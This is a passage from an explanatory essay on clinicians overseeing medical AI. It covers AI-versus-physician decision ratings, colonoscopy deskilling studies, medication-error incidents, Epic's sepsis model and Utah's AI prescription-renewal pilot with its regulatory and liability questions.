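| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Optimal or reasonable | 86% | 79% |
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The first and last rows are from epocrates, which reports that the physician's and the AI's decisions were equally good in the remaining 67.9% of cases. The AI's decision was better nearly twice as often as the physician's. If the ratings are right, always using the AI's recommendation would have improved the average quality of decisions on these visits, but it would have replaced a better decision by the physician in about one case in nine.

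The disagreements may not all be overrides, because many physicians may not have seen the AI's advice. ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care* reports that Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author of the study and chief medical officer of the Cedars-Sinai Medical Network, says the study's major uncertainty is whether physicians "scrolled down" to the AI's suggestions. For visits where they did not, the study compares AI alone with a physician alone, and the remedy might be as simple as moving the advice to the top of the screen.

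The study relied on expert raters rather than patients' outcomes, so it could assess recommendations that nobody carried out, which health records can't do. This works only if the raters' judgement is reliable, and Shahriar gives several reasons for doubt. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health sponsored the study and helped extract the data, rate the cases and analyse the results, and eight of its employees were co-authors. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician disagreed, the first two raters differed so much that a third was needed. For instance, one might have called a decision optimal and the other inadequate. Shahriar notes that the published account does not explain why experts disagreed so much about simple complaints, or report whether the third opinion tended to favour the AI or the physician.

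Another difficulty is that the researchers scored both the AI and the physicians only on visits where the AI was confident enough to answer, so the sample favoured cases that were easy for the AI. A reader of Shahriar's essay commented that his own decisions would look stellar if he could exclude the 21% of cases he was least sure about. That is a little unfair, because the physicians' scores left out the same visits. A fairer test would also rate physicians on the cases where they felt confident, or score both on all the visits.

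Declining to answer is also a strength if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. A clinic could then let the software handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to physicians, as Rajpurkar proposes for X-rays. On these figures, the clinic would still need physicians for about a fifth of even its common, well-documented complaints, and for all the patients the study left out.

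### Colonoscopy after AI

Records can also show how clinicians perform once an algorithm stops helping them. The JAMA essay's evidence of deskilling comes from a study of doctors at four Polish centres that introduced colonoscopy software in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

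Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

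This design avoids some of the usual problem with overrides, because the centres switched the AI on or off by date and the doctors did not choose when to use it. But the researchers compared different patients in two periods, without randomisation, and other things changed between the periods. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived, adjusted for age group and sex. The adjustment could not fully account for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation and existing trends as possible explanations.

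In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers say they were surprised that detection fell more at centres that started with higher rates. They take this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Those higher starting rates may instead have been partly due to luck, in which case they would probably have fallen without any AI.

The clinical importance is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they do not show that doctors started to miss advanced adenomas or cancers.

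#### A Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

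| | Poland | Norway, less experienced | Norway, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Growth counted | Adenoma | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Found before AI | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| Found with AI | outside the main comparison | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Found without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment, their results once the AI was removed were not clearly different from those before they used it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

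This is reassuring, but it doesn't disprove the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the change in odds between the first and last stages ran from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%, which is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also made no clear difference to these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, which makes that group's result less certain.

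Two other publications suggest that doctors can learn from working with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded from the records of six doctors that training with AI improved their later work. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the result of a study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal". Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a plausible risk, and one study has found it, but it is not an established effect of using AI.

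### What deskilling would mean for a human backup

Even if the Polish result is real, the centres should not necessarily remove the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the AI on and lose 6 points with it off, overall detection would improve when the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. However, the two figures come from different studies, and if the doctors in the 20 trials already relied on AI, part of the 8.1-point gain may only make up for skill they had lost.

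A short breakdown would also have little effect on average detection. If the AI were unavailable one day in a hundred and detection fell by 6 points on that day, overall detection would fall by 0.06 points. A small average loss is less reassuring in an intensive care unit, where a single day of poor decisions could kill several patients.

Deskilling matters more when the AI fails and nobody notices. During a power cut, doctors know they are working without the software and can slow down, call a colleague or postpone an examination. If the software stops marking a certain kind of growth, a doctor who depends on the marks has no reason to look harder.

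The JAMA essay cites deskilling as a reason to remove the physician, but removing physicians would also end the daily practice that maintains their skills. Hospitals would then have to plan and pay for separate training for the doctors Emanuel expects them to need during computer failures. The question is narrower in colonoscopy, because a doctor has to guide the instrument and remove the growths whether or not software helps find them.

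Scheduling regular work without AI may not be enough to protect doctors' skill. After the Polish centres introduced the software, 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the study (47%) took place with it switched off, and detection without AI still fell. If AI caused the fall, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it. The decline appeared within about three months in doctors with decades of experience, which seems fast for a loss of ability. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the software, and reminders might be enough to fix that. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing psychological techniques that make doctors think a case through for themselves, along with AI that explains its suggestions.

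Practising without AI on real patients would also leave some growths undetected. If AI finds an adenoma in 8 more patients out of every 100, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about eight more people per 100 examined. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this. Because the hospital would know what each recording contains, it could immediately tell doctors what they had missed and measure their unaided detection from year to year. It could also add false marks to some recordings, or leave out correct ones, to test whether doctors notice the software's errors.

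## Incidents, and Utah's prescription renewals without a physician

Hospital records can show how often clinicians depart from an algorithm, but they show little about how an error gets past everyone who might have stopped it. Investigations of individual incidents can show this, because investigators work out who saw what and when. They cannot provide rates, however, because hospitals investigate when a patient is harmed and not the many times when the same shortcut did no harm or someone stopped an error.

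### A sedative and a paralysing drug

In December 2017, a 75-year-old woman recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was waiting for a scan. She was anxious about the enclosed scanner, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping out across the unit, went to get it from an automated dispensing cabinet, which releases the drugs a pharmacist has approved for each patient.

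Vaught typed "VE", but the search did not find Versed because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override function, which lets nurses choose from a wider list without waiting for a pharmacist, typed "VE" again and took the first result. It was vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cap carried a warning that the drug causes paralysis. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, whereas midazolam comes as a liquid. The scanning area had no bar-code reader to compare the vial with the order. Vaught gave the injection and left, and nobody monitored the patient's breathing. Staff found the patient unresponsive about half an hour later, and she died the next day.

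The override was a mistake, because the cabinet's restriction would have stopped the nurse from taking out the wrong drug. The case also shows how overrides can become routine. Vaught said that nurses were using the function every day to get around technical problems, and that this patient's care had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A hospital witness testified that the problems had ended weeks earlier.

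Removing the override function would have prevented this death, but nurses need the override when a patient will die before a pharmacist can respond. Requiring at least five letters in the cabinet's search would also have prevented the death, because "VERSE" does not match vecuronium. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, has since recommended that minimum.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

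Wachter described the other case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. In 2013, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease was in his own hospital, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The boy took one tablet of an antibiotic, containing 160 mg of its main ingredient, twice a day. The error took six steps:

1. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by body weight for children under 40 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, or 193 mg.
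2. No tablet matched that amount, so a pharmacist asked her to change the order to 160 mg.
3. She typed 160, but the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The order became about 6,180 mg, or 38½ tablets.
4. The software warned of an overdose. The doctor dismissed the alert, and so did the pharmacist.
5. A robot in the pharmacy packed the tablets.
6. The nurse thought the dose was strange, but the bar-code reader confirmed that the tablets matched the order, and she gave them to him.

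Some hours later the boy had a seizure and briefly stopped breathing. He recovered.

Three trained people checked this dose, and it still reached the patient. The doctor and the pharmacist saw many unimportant alerts, as clinicians using prescribing software generally do. The nurse had the best evidence, a heap of tablets in front of her, but she took the scan as proof that the dose was right. The scanner could only check whether the tablets matched the incorrect order.

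The case partly supports both sides of the argument about removing people. Software that calculated the dose itself would not have needed a doctor to choose the units. But the robot packed the overdose exactly as ordered, where a person might have questioned it. A dose limit that nobody could override would have stopped the order, provided someone had set it correctly.

### Sepsis alerts that nurses had to follow

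Unlike the software's warning at UCSF, many hospital warnings are wrong. Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis (33%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures.

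Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. That reply answers only part of the criticism, because tuning the alert level lets a hospital trade missed cases against false alarms but does not change how well the model ranks patients. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

In 2024, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, examined when the model's scores became accurate. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when the team used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from records of what clinicians did once they suspected an infection.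 If a hospital had removed those clinicians, the model would have lost its most useful input.

A model this weak can still help in the right setting. In a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department, staff who received Epic's sepsis warnings gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without them, and their patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. Doctors and pharmacists received the warnings and decided what to do.

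Nurses have described workplaces where they had less freedom to decide. An oncology nurse in Sacramento told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that she had to draw blood after a sepsis alert that she believed was false because leukaemia could explain her patient's results. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval but risked discipline if she was wrong. In 2025, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told reporters about an alert that called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. He realised that the patient was on dialysis and that the fluid could harm them. A supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol, and the patient received a slower infusion only after a doctor stepped in.

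These alerts may not have come from Epic's model, and two accounts can't show how common such pressure is. But if a hospital punishes wrong overrides and not wrong acceptances, as these accounts describe, nurses will override less. In the error formula, both the catch rate and the false override rate will then fall, even though the hospital still formally has a human in the loop.

### How the Utah pilot works

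Utah is testing the opposite arrangement, which gradually removes human approval. A 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend selected rules for companies that want to try AI products. Its first agreement on prescription renewals is with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. They signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and the service started around the start of 2026.

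The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the renewal process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software reads the label and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If a renewal fits the guidelines, the software can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

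The software must pass a case to a physician if the dispensing record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI.

Physician review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review under the agreement |
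|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, rather than 250 patients overall. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and physicians might never review a renewal of the rarer ones. The agreement groups the drugs into roughly nine classes, so 250 prescriptions in each would mean more than 2,000 reviews.

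Finding no serious errors would still leave considerable uncertainty about the true rate. By the rule of thumb used for the AMIE study, it could be as high as 1.2% after 250 patients. After 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 patients.

The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and metformin for diabetes, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on either.

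### The claim of 99.2% agreement

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Two of the study's eight authors are the company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Oskowitz told Politico the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

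The same study found that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits. The leading diagnoses differed for about 95 patients, yet the treatment plans did not match in only four visits. Many urgent-care complaints call for similar treatment. For example, a cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and a painkiller. Agreement on treatment was therefore an easy test to pass.

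The AI and the clinician can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a decision was safe. The four mismatches could also matter more than the 496 matches if one of them involved a dangerous drug. Even a perfect score in urgent care would be weak evidence about renewals. Urgent care requires working out what is wrong with a patient today, while a renewal requires judging whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does, which may depend on a kidney test or a hospital stay since then.

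High agreement is also easy to reach on renewals. If 95% of requests deserved approval, a program that approved every one would agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time but catch none of the patients who should not get the drug.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members argued that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to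 judge whether the drug caused it.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter and that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not support phase three, which removes that safeguard.

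The board unanimously ratified its letter at a public meeting on 21 May. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a warning from the board's chair, Alan Smith, that an AI's interpretation is only as good as its information, and that patients may leave out medical history, deliberately or not. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record a representative of the national federation of state medical boards explaining that the federation's guidance covers AI as a tool for clinicians, and that it had written none for autonomous use. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

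#### What the software cannot see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the problem of missing history. Surescripts records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but a full health record also contains test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and notes from hospital stays. If a hospital doctor stops a drug because it is damaging the patient's kidneys, the old prescription may still look active in the dispensing data. The patient then has to know about the change and mention it. This shifts the job of supplying information from a clinician to the patient, who is often less able to do it.

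The Office argues in defence that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill from their own records. The comparison is fair, and the board's letter describes a more careful renewal than many patients get. But the pilot covers chronic disease, where the Office concedes that long-term records matter most.

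It decided against making access to health records compulsory, partly because 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record patients' reasons for declining. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for other drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list.

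### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

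For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first physician questioned six or seven of those, which a second physician then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That leaves about two renewals per 100 requests that neither physician would approve as they stood.

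The 97% figure is based on a lenient standard, since one approval was enough to count. But if the second physicians were right, about two thirds of the first physicians' objections were unnecessary, which fits the view of human checking in the JAMA essay. An unnecessary request for a blood test is a mild false override, since the patient gets the drug late rather than not at all.

The physicians who judged the renewals worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review. A more basic limit is that the physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered. They could notice a missing test, but not a hospital stay the patient had forgotten to mention. The results mostly test the AI's reasoning, not the quality of the information it reasoned from. The published figures also lack a comparison with ordinary renewals, so they don't show whether a busy clinic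 approves more or fewer than two doubtful renewals per 100 requests.

There is very little evidence on patient harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and disagreements between the AI and physicians that posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the Office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. Because physicians were approving every renewal, this record shows how safe the AI and the physicians were together.

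The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check a 10% sample of cases in phase two. That would be a much weaker check than the full review in the agreement.

In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health's software will write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's pilot. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's programme (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

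### Harm from lapsed medication

The case for the pilot rests more on the harm from people running out of medicine than on the software's accuracy. The state's memorandum cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. People without a regular doctor may wait weeks for an appointment, while the software can respond in minutes, at night and in several languages, for $4.

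Only part of that harm comes from expired prescriptions. People also stop taking drugs because they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot pay. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes the cost of the drug, which faster renewal does not lower.

To show whether AI renewals reduce harm, the pilot would have to measure how many users would otherwise have run out of medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions, that 3% of them should have waited for a test, and that 2% of those patients come to harm. That is six people. If 5% of the 10,000 would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and 2% of those would have come to harm, the service has spared ten people, more than it harmed. If only 2% would have gone without, it has spared four and done more harm than good.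 People who sign up for a quick online renewal may have had other ways to get one.

The state plans to measure adherence in later phases. A stronger test would offer AI renewal to a randomly chosen half of patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, then compare the two halves on hospital visits and days without medicine. Adding a group whose pharmacist could extend the prescription would also help, because software is only one way to avoid waiting for a doctor. As in the smart-speaker trial of insulin, much of the benefit may come from avoiding that wait.

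### What the law requires of a person

State licensing laws generally reserve prescribing for physicians and certain other professionals. Utah's licensing division has not licensed Doctronic's AI, but has promised not to enforce certain rules against the company while it keeps to their agreement. Federal law still applies, and a state cannot waive it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. In January the agency had declined to comment on the programme, saying the issue was outside its remit. Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) describes the result as a regulatory vacuum between the state and federal governments.

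Whether the FDA regulates software can also depend on whether a person is involved. Under a 2016 federal law, certain programs that advise clinicians do not count as medical devices if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The software can escape regulation even if the clinician never does this review, and busy clinicians seldom do.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring in Article 14 that developers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, whereas the nurse in Nevada was competent but apparently lacked the authority.

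Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a category that usually includes medical devices.

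### Why a signature may not reduce error

It is easier for a law to require a physician's signature than to ensure that the physician reviews each decision carefully. If the physician approves everything, patients face the same risk as they would with the AI alone, but the physician becomes responsible for its errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

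Suppose a physician has to sign 200 renewals an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If a patient's kidneys have failed since the last prescription and the screen does not show it, the physician won't discover it in that time, however careful they are. The threat of a lawsuit might lead the physician to refuse more renewals, but without better information, many of those refused would be patients who needed the drug.

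In the Vanderbilt case, a jury convicted Vaught in 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and a judge sentenced her to probation. A conviction may make other nurses more careful, but it may also make them less willing to report their own mistakes. Hospitals learn from those reports about faults such as a search that fails on a brand name.

In Utah's pilots, the clinician named on a prescription is even further removed from the decision. Doctronic's agreement shields a clinician from licensing penalties for merely being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although its chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that no person writes them. Shielding clinicians is fairer than blaming them for decisions they did not make, but a patient who reads the name on the label could reasonably think that someone had considered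 the case.

If the clinician isn't responsible, the company has to be, but Doctronic's terms were inconsistent. Its malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Yet the state found that the company's terms of service disclaimed all liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Michelle Mello also considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. The state has proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. These changes would do more for safety than adding a physician's signature, because the company can change the questions its software asks, the records it consults and the drugs on its list.
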